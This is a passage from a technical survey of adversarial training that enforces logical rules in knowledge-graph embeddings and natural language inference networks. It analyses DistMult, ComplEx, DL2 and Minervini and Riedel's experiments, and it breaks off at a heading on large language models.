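Summing over all pairs gives an upper bound proportional to Σ ℓ(δ_i), which no longer involves any entity. With ℓ(s) = max(0, s), this sum is the cube formula, so the same expression exactly equals the worst violation and is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the total violation. Demeester and colleagues add a margin of 0.01 inside the maximum so that the gradient doesn't vanish before the rule holds.

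### Gradient ascent over entity vectors

Minervini and colleagues give exact formulas for symmetry and for implications with a single condition. For rules such as transitivity, which has two conditions, they use a search as part of a method they call Adversarial Set Regularization. The "set" is the group of vectors that the adversary assigns to the rule's variables, such as the three vectors for X, Y and Z in transitivity.

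In each round, the adversary starts from the vectors of randomly chosen entities and moves them along the gradient of the violation loss. To keep them in the allowed set, it sets components above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0 if the set is the cube, or divides each vector by its length if the set is the sphere.

As a small example of the search, let δ = (0.3, −0.5), so that the worst violation on the cube is 0.3, and start with every component of h_X and h_Y at 0.5. The score difference is 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.05, and its gradient with respect to each vector is (0.15, −0.25). After one step of size 1, both vectors are (0.65, 0.25) and the difference is about 0.096, so the rule is broken. After three steps, with the first component clipped at 1, both vectors are (1, 0.0625) and the difference is 0.298, close to the maximum.

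However, this calculation used the plain difference between the scores. The violation loss and its gradient are both zero at the starting point, because the rule holds there. The algorithm printed in Minervini and colleagues' paper follows the gradient of this clipped loss, so it would return the vectors it started with. Their derivation of the exact formulas avoids the problem by first maximizing the plain difference, then replacing a negative result with zero. The same order would work in the search for any rule with this loss.

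For a one-condition rule in DistMult, ascent on the plain difference reaches the exact maximum from any start strictly inside the cube, with enough sufficiently small steps. Positive δ_i push their components towards 1 and negative ones towards 0, and no component interferes with another. Neural networks with several layers don't have this structure.

### DL2's nested problem

For DL2, Fischer and colleagues start from a probability. Let R(x, z, θ) be a rule about a training example x, an input z that the adversary controls, and the weights θ. They want weights for which the rule is most likely to hold for every z in the set A:

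$$\max_\theta \; \Pr_x\big[\,\forall z \in A:\; R(x, z, \theta)\,\big]$$

This is the same as making a counterexample as unlikely as possible. If the bracket [not R] stands for 1 when the network breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z \in A}\, [\text{not } R(x, z, \theta)]\Big]$$

The problem now has two nested parts, one for the adversary and one for the weights. The bracket is flat, so it provides no gradient for either. Fischer and colleagues replace it with two DL2 losses. The adversary minimizes L(not R), the loss of the negated rule, to find an input z*. Training then minimizes L(R), the loss of the rule, at z*.

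The rule usually includes a limit on z, and this limit causes trouble if it stays inside the loss. One of Fischer and colleagues' examples requires that if no pixel of z differs from x by more than ε, the network's raw score for the correct class y must exceed a threshold c. The negation is "z is within ε of x, and the score is at most c", so DL2's loss for the adversary is

$$L(\text{not } R) = \max(0,\; \|x - z\|_\infty - \epsilon) + \max(0,\; \text{score}_y(z) - c)$$

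where the first norm is the largest change in any pixel. The two terms can have very different sizes. Suppose that moving 0.01 outside the box lowers the class score by 0.5. The first term rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.5, so a gradient step leaves the box. Outside the box, however, the rule makes no demand on the network. L(R) is therefore zero there, the weights get no gradient, and the whole search was wasted.

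Fischer and colleagues take such limits out of the loss and enforce them by projection, which moves z to the nearest point of the allowed set. They do this for convex sets with a fast projection method, such as boxes, balls and line segments. For a box, projection clips each coordinate to its allowed range. If a pixel of x is 0.50 and ε is 0.3, and a step takes the pixel to 0.90, projection moves it back to 0.80. Convexity guarantees that the nearest point is unique. The adversary then only has to lower max(0, score_y(z) − c), and no longer has to balance two terms on different scales.

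Their training algorithm extracts the convex set B from the rule once, before training starts. It then alternates as usual between finding z* for each example in a batch, using projected gradient descent within B, and updating the weights with the gradient of L(R) at these points. If a rule has no free input z, as when it only compares images in the training set, the algorithm skips the search.

### Any counterexample or the worst one

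DL2's adversary searches for any violation of the rule, not the largest one. The bracket [not R] equals 1 at every counterexample, so a slight violation solves the adversary's problem as well as a severe one. The same is true of L(not R), the loss that replaces the bracket. By the theorem on DL2's translation, this loss is zero exactly at the counterexamples, where the negated rule is true.

In the example with the class score, let the threshold c be 2. Suppose the score is 6 at the starting image and 1.9 at one nearby image in the box, and falls as low as −3 at another:

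| Class score | L(not R), which the adversary lowers | L(R), the size of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 0 | 5 |

The search begins with a loss of 4 and moves downhill until the class score drops below 2. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so a plain gradient step no longer changes the image. The adversary may therefore return an image with a score of 1.9, even though a violation fifty times as large exists in the same box. How far the search goes past the threshold depends mainly on the size of its last step. An adversary that maximized L(R) would continue to a score of −3 once past the threshold, but it would have no gradient to follow at the starting image. The signed difference c − score_y(z), which Quantitative Linear Logic would follow, provides a gradient on both sides of the threshold.

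Fischer and colleagues report running 5 to 50 search steps, depending on the rule and the dataset. They don't say whether the search stops at the first counterexample, but with plain gradient steps this makes no difference, because the remaining steps wouldn't move the image.

Rules with several conditions strengthen the preference for easy counterexamples. The negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B", and DL2 translates "or" as a product. If A holds with 0.1 to spare and B with 0.5 to spare, the adversary's loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Its gradient multiplies the slope of A by 0.5 and the slope of B by 0.1. If the two slopes are similar in size, the search moves mainly towards breaking A, the condition closer to failing, even if it could find a much larger violation of B.

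Whether this is a weakness depends on the aim of training. If the aim is to have no counterexamples at all, both adversaries serve it. Once training has repaired the slight violation, the next search has to go further to find another, so the region without counterexamples can grow. Constraint accuracy also matches DL2's objective, because it counts cases and ignores how badly the network fails in each. The difference between the adversaries matters when training ends with some violations left. An adversary that looks for the worst violation directs training at the most severe failures, while DL2's adversary may use many updates on borderline cases. The difference also matters for the objective with an inner maximum of V, because the violation at DL2's z* can be far below that maximum.

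### A lower bound on the maximum

An adversary that searches for the worst violation finds only a lower bound on it. Training lowers the violation at the input the search returned, but the true maximum can stay the same or rise. If the upper bound of Demeester and colleagues is zero, no violation exists, which a search cannot guarantee. Some solvers compute upper bounds for trained networks, but they need much more computation.

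Gradient search stops at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the violation. If V has one peak of 0.2 and another of 0.7 in the same box, a search that starts on the slope of the first peak returns 0.2. The usual remedy is to restart from several random points and keep the largest violation found.

Mądry and colleagues studied how much restarts help in image classification. They ran projected gradient search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, until the loss stopped rising. The local maxima were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that one run is often nearly as good as many. They acknowledge that isolated maxima with a much larger loss could still exist. If the search reaches such a maximum from only a millionth of the box, 100,000 random starts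 miss it about 90 percent of the time. They also tested only the classification loss around individual images. A violation loss may be harder to maximize if it has flat regions or compares the network's outputs at several inputs.

The choice of search matters most when the search is weak. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against an adversary that takes a single large gradient step. The network then classified 90.9 percent of test images correctly under the same one-step attack, but 0.0 percent under an attack with seven smaller steps. Training had removed the violations that the one-step search could find but left others within the same limits on pixel changes. Minervini and colleagues also use a single adversary step in their experiments on synthetic databases. Gradient ascent faces few obstacles in DistMult, so using a single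 step is less risky there than in a deep network, but one step from a random start can still end well short of the maximum.

### The right gradient for training

Suppose the search finds the worst input z*. Changing the weights also changes which input is worst, but the weight update leaves this out by holding z* fixed. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the omission is harmless.

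As Mądry and colleagues state it, the theorem requires a compact allowed set, which for inputs described by finitely many numbers means one that is bounded and includes its boundary. V must also be differentiable in the weights for every input, with a gradient that varies continuously with the weights and the input together. If exactly one input z* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{z \in A} V(z; \theta) = \nabla_\theta V(z^*; \theta)$$

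A one-dimensional example shows why. Let V = θz − z²/2, with z between −5 and 5. For any θ in the same range, the worst input is z = θ, so the maximum violation is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 2 is 2. Holding z fixed at 2 and differentiating V with respect to θ gives z, which is also 2. The slopes match because V is flat in z at its peak, so the small shift in the worst input when θ changes slightly has almost no effect on V.

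If the search stops short of the maximum, the result is only approximate. At z = 1.5, the violation is 1.875, about 6 percent too low, while the gradient is 1.5, which is 25 percent too low. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the adversary solves its problem only approximately, although such training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues offer a partial justification for local maxima, which is to apply the theorem to a smaller allowed set where the local maximum is the overall maximum. The training step then reduces the worst violation in that smaller set, but not necessarily in the rest of A. This argument doesn't cover a search that stops at the first slight violation, because that input is usually not a local maximum of V.

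A separate problem arises when several inputs tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst input lowers the maximum, provided that this gradient isn't zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the maximum at any learning rate. The original proof showed that the maximum rises in the direction of the gradient, but when inputs tie, it doesn't necessarily fall in the opposite direction.

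Two weights u and w are enough to see this. Suppose that two inputs have violations

$$V_1 = 0.5 + u + w, \qquad V_2 = 0.5 - 2u + w$$

and that both weights start at zero, so the two violations tie at 0.5. The adversary returns the first input, where the gradient is (1, 1). A step of size 0.1 against it sets both weights to −0.1. V₁ falls to 0.3, but V₂ rises to 0.6, and so the worst violation is larger than before. Lowering w alone by 0.1 would have brought both down to 0.4. Averaging the two gradients also works here, because a step of 0.1 against the average gives 0.45 and 0.30. This is an argument for training on several violations at once, as Minervini and Riedel do with sentences.

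Training tends to produce exact ties because the worst-case penalty lowers the largest violation until it meets the next largest, after which either may be the largest. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the best direction depends on all the worst inputs, of which there may be infinitely many, and that the method of Latorre and colleagues approximates this direction from a finite number of them. It is less clear how much the problem matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary training with projected gradient search still does better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, both common components, and that current theory cannot explain why.

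DistMult again allows a stronger result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem for functions that are convex in the weights. For these functions, the gradient at any worst input is a subgradient, the slope of a flat surface that touches the maximum at the current weights and never rises above it. A step against a subgradient can still increase the penalty, as in the example with u and w. But if other weights have a lower penalty, a small enough step always brings the current weights closer to them. This version applies to DistMult's violation of a one-condition rule, which is linear in the relation vectors when the entity vectors are fixed. It does not apply to transitivity, because the smaller of two linear scores is not a convex function.

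### Vectors that belong to no entity

The adversary of Minervini and colleagues can return vectors that represent no entity in the database. The main advantage is that it can search a continuous space instead of choosing among actual entities. WN18, a database of relations between English word senses, has 40,943 entities, so a rule such as transitivity, which involves three, would require choosing among about 69 trillion ordered triples.

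Free vectors also ensure that the violation loss changes only the relation vectors, which affect every entity. If an adversary instead picks two real entities, training can remove the violation by adjusting their vectors and leaving the relations as they are. Minervini and colleagues argue that this can generalize poorly to entities that training seldom samples.

The drawback is that the penalty may target violations that no real entity would cause. On the sphere, it pushes "professor at" and "employee of" towards equality even if the one-way rule already holds throughout the database. The cube has the same problem with transitivity. Take a relation in DistMult with θ_{r,i} = 1 for some component i. Give X and Z the value 0.5 in that component and Y the value 1, and set all other components to zero. Both facts in the body, r(X, Y) and r(Y, Z), score 0.5, but r(X, Z) scores only 0.25. For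 any other positive θ_{r,i}, the size of the violation is proportional to θ_{r,i}. If θ_{r,i} is negative, the adversary can set X and Z to 1 and Y to 0, which makes the body zero and the head negative. Only a relation vector of zeros satisfies transitivity over the whole cube, and it gives every possible fact the same score.

The loss on known facts keeps training away from this useless solution, so the penalty for transitivity can't reach zero in a DistMult model that has learned anything about the relation. Reducing the penalty may still remove violations among real entities, but its weight λ then sets a trade-off between satisfying the rule and fitting the facts.

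The largest violation that a gradient search finds among free vectors can also be larger or smaller than the worst violation in the database. Real entities are some of the points in the cube, so the exact maximum over the cube is an upper bound on their worst violation, but the search may stop below that maximum. This is mostly not a problem for images, because every point of the box with valid pixel values is an image that the network could receive.

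## Experiments on knowledge graphs

A penalty on free vectors is useful only if it improves the model's predictions about real entities. Minervini and colleagues tested whether it does with DistMult and ComplEx, first on small artificial databases and then on parts of two real ones, Freebase (which stores general facts) and WordNet (the source of WN18).

The task on the real databases is link prediction. The model gets a fact with one entity missing, such as "Marie Curie has the nationality ?", and ranks all entities by how well they fill the gap. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over the correct answers, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. Hits@10 is the percentage of correct answers that rank among the first ten. Because a question can have several correct answers, both measures use "filtered" rankings, which leave out every other fact already known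 to be true, as *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (2017) explains.

### Rules that the data do not contain

For the artificial databases, Minervini and colleagues took 30 entities and chose each pair with probability 0.1, which gives about 90 pairs. They then combined each chosen pair with each of 15 relations, again with probability 0.1, and got 135 training facts. They generated ten rules of one type by picking relations at random, independently of the facts, so the training facts contain no evidence of the rules.

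The test set consists of every new fact that follows from the training facts and the rules, together with one false fact for each, made by changing the pair of entities. A model does well if it scores the true facts above the false ones. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which tracks how many accepted facts are true as the threshold for accepting them falls. It is 100 for a perfect ordering and about 50 for a random one, since half of the test facts are true. The table gives averages over ten repetitions with new facts and rules, for entity vectors in the unit cube:

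| Rule | DistMult, no rules | DistMult, adversary | ComplEx, no rules | ComplEx, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(X, Y) ⇒ r(Y, X) | 96.0 | 95.9 | 45.0 | 90.6 |
| r(X, Y) ⇒ s(X, Y) | 59.2 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| r(X, Y) ⇒ s(Y, X) | 59.6 | 76.6 | 54.7 | 87.5 |
| r(X, Y) and r(Y, Z) ⇒ r(X, Z) | 45.0 | 65.9 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| r(X, Y) and s(Y, Z) ⇒ t(X, Z) | 41.9 | 44.9 | 39.1 | 40.3 |

On symmetry, adding the adversary doubles ComplEx's result but does not improve DistMult's. DistMult treats every relation as symmetric, so r(Y, X) gets the same high score as the training fact r(X, Y). This is why DistMult reaches 96.0 and why the adversary finds no violations.

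Without the adversary, both models score about 60 on simple implication, although the data contain no evidence of the rule. This is probably because the pair X, Y in any training fact r(X, Y) is one of the 90 chosen pairs, which are more likely than random pairs to have other relations too. The adversary adds about 25 points.

Transitivity is harder, and part of the difficulty may come from the training procedure. A database lists only true facts, so training makes false ones by replacing one entity in a true fact. Suppose r(a, b) and r(b, c) are both training facts. Replacing b with c in the first gives r(a, c), which the rule implies is true. The data loss can then push down the same score that the violation loss pushes up. This conflict can't fully explain the results below 50, because the rule with three different relations starts just as low without it.

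For that last rule, all four results in the table are worse than a random ordering, although Minervini and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. On the unit sphere, the adversary raises DistMult from 39.5 to 49.8 and ComplEx from 37.8 to 45.4. The allowed set may be one reason the results are still so poor. In DistMult, if r and s each have a positive component, some vectors in the cube break the rule whatever the vector for t is. Training can reduce the penalty by weakening r and s, which does not help the model to predict t. *Knowledge Reasoning via Jointly Modeling Knowledge Graphs and Soft Rules* (2023) cites an earlier finding that ComplEx cannot model composition, the chaining of two relations into a third, which may also limit it here.

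Minervini and colleagues do not report the spread across the ten repetitions, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The second and third rules are equivalent in DistMult, yet its results with the adversary differ by almost ten points between the two rules.

In one set of runs, the adversary searched for the worst violation with a single gradient step, while in a second set exact formulas supplied the true maximum. On the cube, using the exact maximum mostly changed the results for the first three rules by about two points or less, though ComplEx fell from 87.5 to 80.2 on the third rule. On the sphere, the exact maximum gave lower results in all six cases, and DistMult dropped from 79.2 to 69.5 on simple implication. This fits the theory, because the exact penalty on the sphere pushes the two relations in an implication towards equality. A single step from real entities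 probably stays closer to inputs that matter. A stronger adversary therefore does not help if the allowed set contains violations the model should tolerate.

### Freebase

The Freebase subset, FB122, covers people, places and sports, with 9,738 entities, 122 relations and 91,638 training facts. It comes with 47 rules, such as that a country contains its capital and that a person speaks the official language of their country of nationality. Some of these rules have exceptions, unlike the rule that contradiction is symmetric.

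Of the 11,243 test facts, 6,186 follow logically from the training facts and the rules. Separating them from the rest shows where the rules help:

| Model | MRR, implied facts | MRR, other facts | MRR, all | Hits@10, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.628 | 72.9 |
| DistMult with adversary | 0.948 | 0.330 | 0.675 | 75.2 |
| ComplEx | 0.887 | 0.329 | 0.641 | 71.9 |
| ComplEx with adversary | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.698 | 75.7 |

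Adversarial regularization hardly improved the vectors for facts that the rules don't imply. ComplEx gains 0.097 on the implied facts and 0.009 on the others. The implied facts are 55 percent of the test set, so they account for about 93 percent of the overall gain. On the other facts, Hits@10 falls slightly, from 46.2 to 45.9 for ComplEx and from 45.3 to 44.9 for DistMult.

The exact formulas again brought no advantage over the search. With them, ComplEx reached an overall MRR of 0.680 and DistMult 0.669.

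The penalty does improve results on implied facts, but a simple program could derive the same facts by applying the rules to the training data. Two easy baselines would have shown how much the penalty adds beyond applying the rules directly. One is to train ComplEx on the database with the derived facts included. The other is to rank answers by rules alone, as *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) did on related datasets with rules mined automatically from the training facts. Minervini and colleagues tried neither baseline in their ComplEx experiments on FB122.

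The experiments also measured rankings, not violations. An implied fact can rank first among all candidates and still score lower than the facts that imply it, which counts as a violation under the paper's loss. The experiments therefore do not show how often the trained models still break the rules.

### WordNet

On WN18, the WordNet subset, the adversary made almost no difference. With or without it, ComplEx had an MRR of 0.942 overall and 0.996 on the implied facts. DistMult moved from 0.850 to 0.851. Minervini and colleagues suggest that the models can learn the rules from the 141,442 training facts. This is easy on WN18 because many of its relations come in reverse pairs, such as "has part" and "part of". Researchers later built a harder version, WN18RR, which *Theoretical Rule-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Connectivity Dependency Discovery* (2020) describes as WN18 without these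 "trivial reversible relations".

If plentiful data make the rules redundant, removing data should make them useful again. Minervini and colleagues kept only a fraction of the training facts for relations that appear in the head of a rule:

| Share of these facts kept | ComplEx, MRR | ComplEx with adversary, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| 30% | 0.418 | 0.423 |
| 40% | 0.480 | 0.484 |
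| 50% | 0.538 | 0.540 |

The gain from the adversary is largest with the least data, as expected, but even there it is tiny. Going from 20 to 30 percent of the facts raises ComplEx's MRR by 0.062, six times as much as the adversary adds at 20 percent. One possible reason is that the removal also took out facts about the relations in the rules' bodies. If "has part" and "part of" imply each other, each is the head of a rule, so both lose most of their facts. The model then often lacks the fact from which it could infer the missing one.

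A rule thus seems to help only when the model does not already learn it from the data and the facts that trigger it are available. The artificial databases meet both conditions and show the largest gains, on the simpler rules. WN18 fails the first condition with full data and perhaps the second with reduced data.

Later work suggests that models can learn many of the rules from FB122's data. In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) tested GNTP, a system that learns rules from the facts instead of receiving them. GNTP reached an MRR of 0.977 on the implied facts of FB122, almost as high as the 0.984 of ComplEx with rules and adversary. The rules it found included "if X is Y's spouse, then Y is X's spouse" and "a place has the time zone of the region that contains it". Its MRR on the other facts was only 0.313, below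 that of plain ComplEx.

### The comparison with KALE

These results don't show that searching for the worst violations matters, because the models without an adversary had no rules. The comparison with KALE (Guo et al., 2016) comes closest to testing this. KALE penalizes violations of the same rules, but grounds them in randomly chosen entities. It is based on TransE, an older link predictor that represents a relation as the difference between two entity vectors.

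Minervini and colleagues report that their method beats KALE both in absolute terms and in its improvement over the base model. Their method's overall MRR on FB122 is 0.698, compared with KALE's 0.523, but plain ComplEx already has 0.641. KALE does better on facts that the rules do not imply, with a Hits@10 of 52.2, compared with 45.9 for ComplEx with the adversary.

The relative improvements, calculated from the published figures for FB122, are mixed:

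| Improvement over the base model | MRR, all | Hits@3, all | Hits@10, all | MRR, implied facts | MRR, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KALE over TransE | 9.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 8.6% | 9.8% |
| Adversary over DistMult | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Adversary over ComplEx | 8.9% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 10.9% | 2.7% |

KALE and the adversary with ComplEx improve overall MRR by about the same amount, and the adversary with DistMult improves it less. The adversary yields larger gains than KALE in Hits@3 with both models, but in Hits@10 only with ComplEx. On the facts outside the rules, KALE improves its base model the most, which is surprising if random groundings generalize poorly, as Minervini and colleagues argue. On WN18, KALE raises TransE's score by 46 percent, from 0.453 to 0.662, while the adversary leaves ComplEx's score unchanged.

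These percentages mostly reflect how much room the base model had to improve. TransE also scores facts differently from ComplEx, and the figures for TransE and KALE come from Guo and colleagues' experiments. A variant of KALE that has no rule penalty and just adds the derived facts to the training set has the same overall MRR on FB122 (0.523) as the version with the penalty.

The experiments lack a control that trains ComplEx with the same violation loss and tuning, but on the vectors of randomly chosen entities. A second control, using random points from the cube, would separate the effect of the search from the effect of using free vectors. The first control matters especially for the artificial databases, where the adversary started at the vectors of random entities and took one step. Its inputs may have stayed close to those vectors, in which case much of the gain could come from simply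 having a rule penalty.

*RulE* (2022), which represents each rule by its own vector, makes a fairer comparison with KALE by using the same base model, TransE, and the same rules. Its results are more accurate than KALE's. With ComplEx and matching rules, it does not beat a competitor that also constrains the entity vectors.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the 2017 experiments. The 2019 paper on GNTP reprints the FB122 figures and adds KBLR, another method that uses the rules. KBLR's MRR of 0.702 is close to the 0.698 of ComplEx with the adversary, and its Hits@10 is higher, at 79.7 against 75.7.

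The 2017 baselines may also have been weak. *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.70 to 0.86 on FB15K, the larger dataset from which FB122 comes. It used no rules, but changed the regularization and training setup and used much longer vectors. The gain of 0.16 is almost three times the 0.057 that the adversary added on FB122. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the datasets differ, but rules might improve a better-trained ComplEx less.

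Researchers who continued to add rules to ComplEx mostly constrained the relation vectors directly, without a search. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* (2018) did this for implications between two relations. It first tuned plain ComplEx, then tuned only the penalty, and used paired t-tests to check whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. Ma, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Rule Injection for ComplEx Embeddings*, extended the approach to rules with several conditions. For an implication with one condition, their requirement is the same one that makes ComplEx's worst violation on the cube zero. For "r₁ and r₂ imply r₃", they require

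$$\text{Re}(r_1 \times r_2)/R \le \text{Re}(r_3), \qquad \text{Im}(r_1 \times r_2)/R = \text{Im}(r_3)$$

where × multiplies the vectors component by component and R is an upper limit on the size of relation vectors.

This avoids the problem that only a vector of zeros satisfies transitivity over the whole cube, but it does so by imposing a weaker condition. In transitivity the three relations are the same, and any real number r between 0 and R satisfies r²/R ≤ r. A relation can therefore meet the condition while the rule's body scores 0.5 and its head 0.25, which the 2017 loss would penalize. Ma and colleagues report Hits@10 about 5 percent higher than ComplEx's on two other datasets, FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10.

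By 2026, work on rules in knowledge graphs had extended to language models. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) compares its model with nine others on four versions of FB15k-237, and none of them trains against an adversary that searches for broken rules.

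## Experiments on natural language inference and language models

A link predictor accepts any vector as an entity, so its adversary can search for violations by following a gradient. A network that reads text takes only words as input, and a small gradient step does not lead from one word to another. Minervini and Riedel (2018) replaced gradient steps with edits to real sentences, and trained three natural language inference networks on the violations they found. Research on large language models has mostly measured contradictions instead, or trained on those found in sampled text.

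### Five rules and how often networks broke them

The 2018 experiments use SNLI, which has about 550,000 training pairs of sentences. Annotators read a premise and wrote sentences that it entails, contradicts or leaves open (labelled "neutral"). The experiments use three networks. cBiLSTM reads the two sentences one after the other, DAM matches words across the two, and ESIM combines both approaches.

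Minervini and Riedel wrote down five rules and counted how often each network's answers on the training pairs broke the first four. The percentages refer to cases in which the rule's body was true according to the network:

| Rule | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| a entails a | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| If a entails b, then b does not contradict a | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
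| If a is neutral towards b, then b does not contradict a | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |
| If a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c | not counted | not counted | not counted |

The three middle rules overlap. Every pair gets exactly one of three answers, so the third and fourth rules together mean that if a does not contradict b, then b does not contradict a, which is the contradiction rule in reverse. The published counts for the three rules add up to the number of training pairs that a network classifies as a contradiction in one order only. This is 25 percent of all pairs for cBiLSTM, 13 percent for DAM and 7 percent for ESIM.

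Sentence length may be part of the reason. Minervini and Riedel observe that violations often occur when the premise and hypothesis differ in length, and that the networks tend to predict entailment from a longer sentence to a shorter one. Swapping premise and hypothesis reverses this pattern.

### Editing sentences to raise the violation

The adversary starts from sentences in the training set or sentences generated by a language model. It creates candidates by changing one word, deleting one subtree of a sentence's parse (a phrase such as "in the ocean"), or inserting a subtree from another sentence in the corpus. It then uses a language model to remove candidates that are not fluent, and returns the remaining candidate with the largest violation loss. The printed algorithm makes only one round of edits, so it searches only close to each starting point.

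One published example begins with the sentences "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". DAM's violation loss for the contradiction rule is 0.01. The adversary replaces "pushing" in the second sentence with "carrying", and the loss rises to 0.92. DAM now gives a probability of 0.93 that the second sentence contradicts the first, but only about 0.01 that the first contradicts the second.

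For transitivity, the search found three sentences, the first about a boy at a water fountain. DAM correctly predicts that the first entails the second, "A male is getting a drink of water", but wrongly predicts that the second entails the third, "A male man is getting a drink of water". It correctly does not predict that the first entails the third, since a boy is not a man. The violation loss lowers the probability of the mistaken entailment, but it also wrongly raises the probability that the first sentence entails the third.

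The fluency condition probably contains a misprint. Minervini and Riedel ask for sentences with low perplexity, meaning sentences to which a language model assigns a high probability. Their formula, however, requires the log-probability to be at most a threshold τ, which favors improbable sentences. Their algorithm also specifies a positive τ, and since a log-probability is never above zero, the printed condition would exclude nothing. They presumably meant an upper limit on perplexity. Some odd sentences still got through, including "A dog is hosting an event" and "A person that is holding".

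### Accuracy before and after training

Minervini and Riedel took networks that they had already trained and continued for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with the violation loss added. They did this on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied text. Test accuracy hardly changed, except for cBiLSTM on MultiNLI:

| Network | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after |
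|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99 | 81.12 | 63.95 | 66.68 |
| DAM | 86.29 | 86.43 | 73.28 | 73.51 |
| ESIM | 87.25 | 87.55 | 75.22 | 75.80 |

Violations fell sharply on the SNLI test pairs, without any loss of accuracy. The adversary had not edited these pairs during training, so the networks had learned something about the rules that carried over to new sentences from the same source.

The most quoted result, a relative gain of 79.6 percent, comes from specially selected test sets. To build each set, Minervini and Riedel scored every SNLI test pair by one network's violation loss in both orders. They took the 100, 500 or 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, included each in both orders, and labelled the reversed order by hand. On the 100 pairs selected with cBiLSTM, regularization raised that network's accuracy from 51.50 to 92.50 percent. On the 100 pairs selected with DAM, it raised DAM's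 accuracy from 47.40 to 83.33 percent.

The selection largely determines the lower figure in each case. If a network labels a pair a contradiction in only one order, at least one of its two answers is wrong, so its accuracy on a test set of such pairs is at most 50 percent. The three unregularized networks scored close to this limit, with 47.40, 52.08 and 51.50 percent on their own sets of 100 pairs. Scores can slightly exceed the limit if a selected pair has a high loss without a change in the network's final answer, or if the human labels are not symmetric.

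The limit does not apply to any other network, regularized or not. Without regularization, ESIM scored 72.40 percent on DAM's set. cBiLSTM scored 56.25 percent, nine points more than DAM, although it is about five points less accurate than DAM on the ordinary test. Any retraining that changed DAM's answers would therefore probably have produced part of its improvement on its own set.

Sets selected with a different network are a fairer test. The table gives accuracy before and after regularization on the sets of 100 pairs:

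| Network | DAM's set | ESIM's set | cBiLSTM's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.40 → 83.33 | 55.73 → 71.35 | 81.50 → 93.00 |
| ESIM | 72.40 → 89.06 | 52.08 → 78.12 | 87.00 → 96.50 |
| cBiLSTM | 56.25 → 85.42 | 47.92 → 73.96 | 51.50 → 92.50 |

The average gain is 34 points on a network's own set and 18 points on the others. On the sets of 1,000 pairs, the gains are 24 and 11 points. The improvement is real, but it is only about half as large when the test pairs were not selected using the network being tested. Some bias may remain, because networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same pairs.

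Regularization seems to have improved DAM mainly on the reversed pairs, in which the two sentences are swapped. DAM's accuracy rose by 28 points on its own set of 1,000 pairs, but by only 0.14 points on the ordinary SNLI test, which has about 10,000 pairs. The same gain on those 1,000 pairs in their original order would have added about 280 correct answers to the SNLI test and raised accuracy there by almost three points. This inference may not hold if DAM lost a similar number of correct answers elsewhere in the test, or if the two results come from different values of λ.

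### Would random pairs have done as well?

Minervini and Riedel do not report results for a network trained for ten more epochs without the violation loss, so extra training alone might explain cBiLSTM's 2.7-point gain on MultiNLI. They also do not report results for a network trained with the violation loss on randomly drawn pairs, so their results do not separate the effect of the search from the effect of the loss.

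Penalizing violations on random training pairs would have been a strong alternative to searching for them here. Before regularization, between 7 and 25 of every 100 random training pairs break the contradiction rule in one order or the other, depending on the network, so the penalty has something to correct at every step without a search. Searching is more valuable later in training, when violations are rare, or for rules that networks seldom break on ordinary sentences.

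*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) trains BERT, a language network that first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, to follow logical rules without an adversary. Without losses for these rules, BERT's predictions of contradiction for one order of a sentence pair were inconsistent with its answers for the other order about 60 percent of the time. More labelled data reduced these violations of symmetry but did not have the same effect on transitivity. Adding losses for both rules almost eliminated the violations. The networks and measurements differ from those in the 2018 experiments, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that a network can learn the symmetry of contradiction without an adversary.

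### Contradictions in large language models

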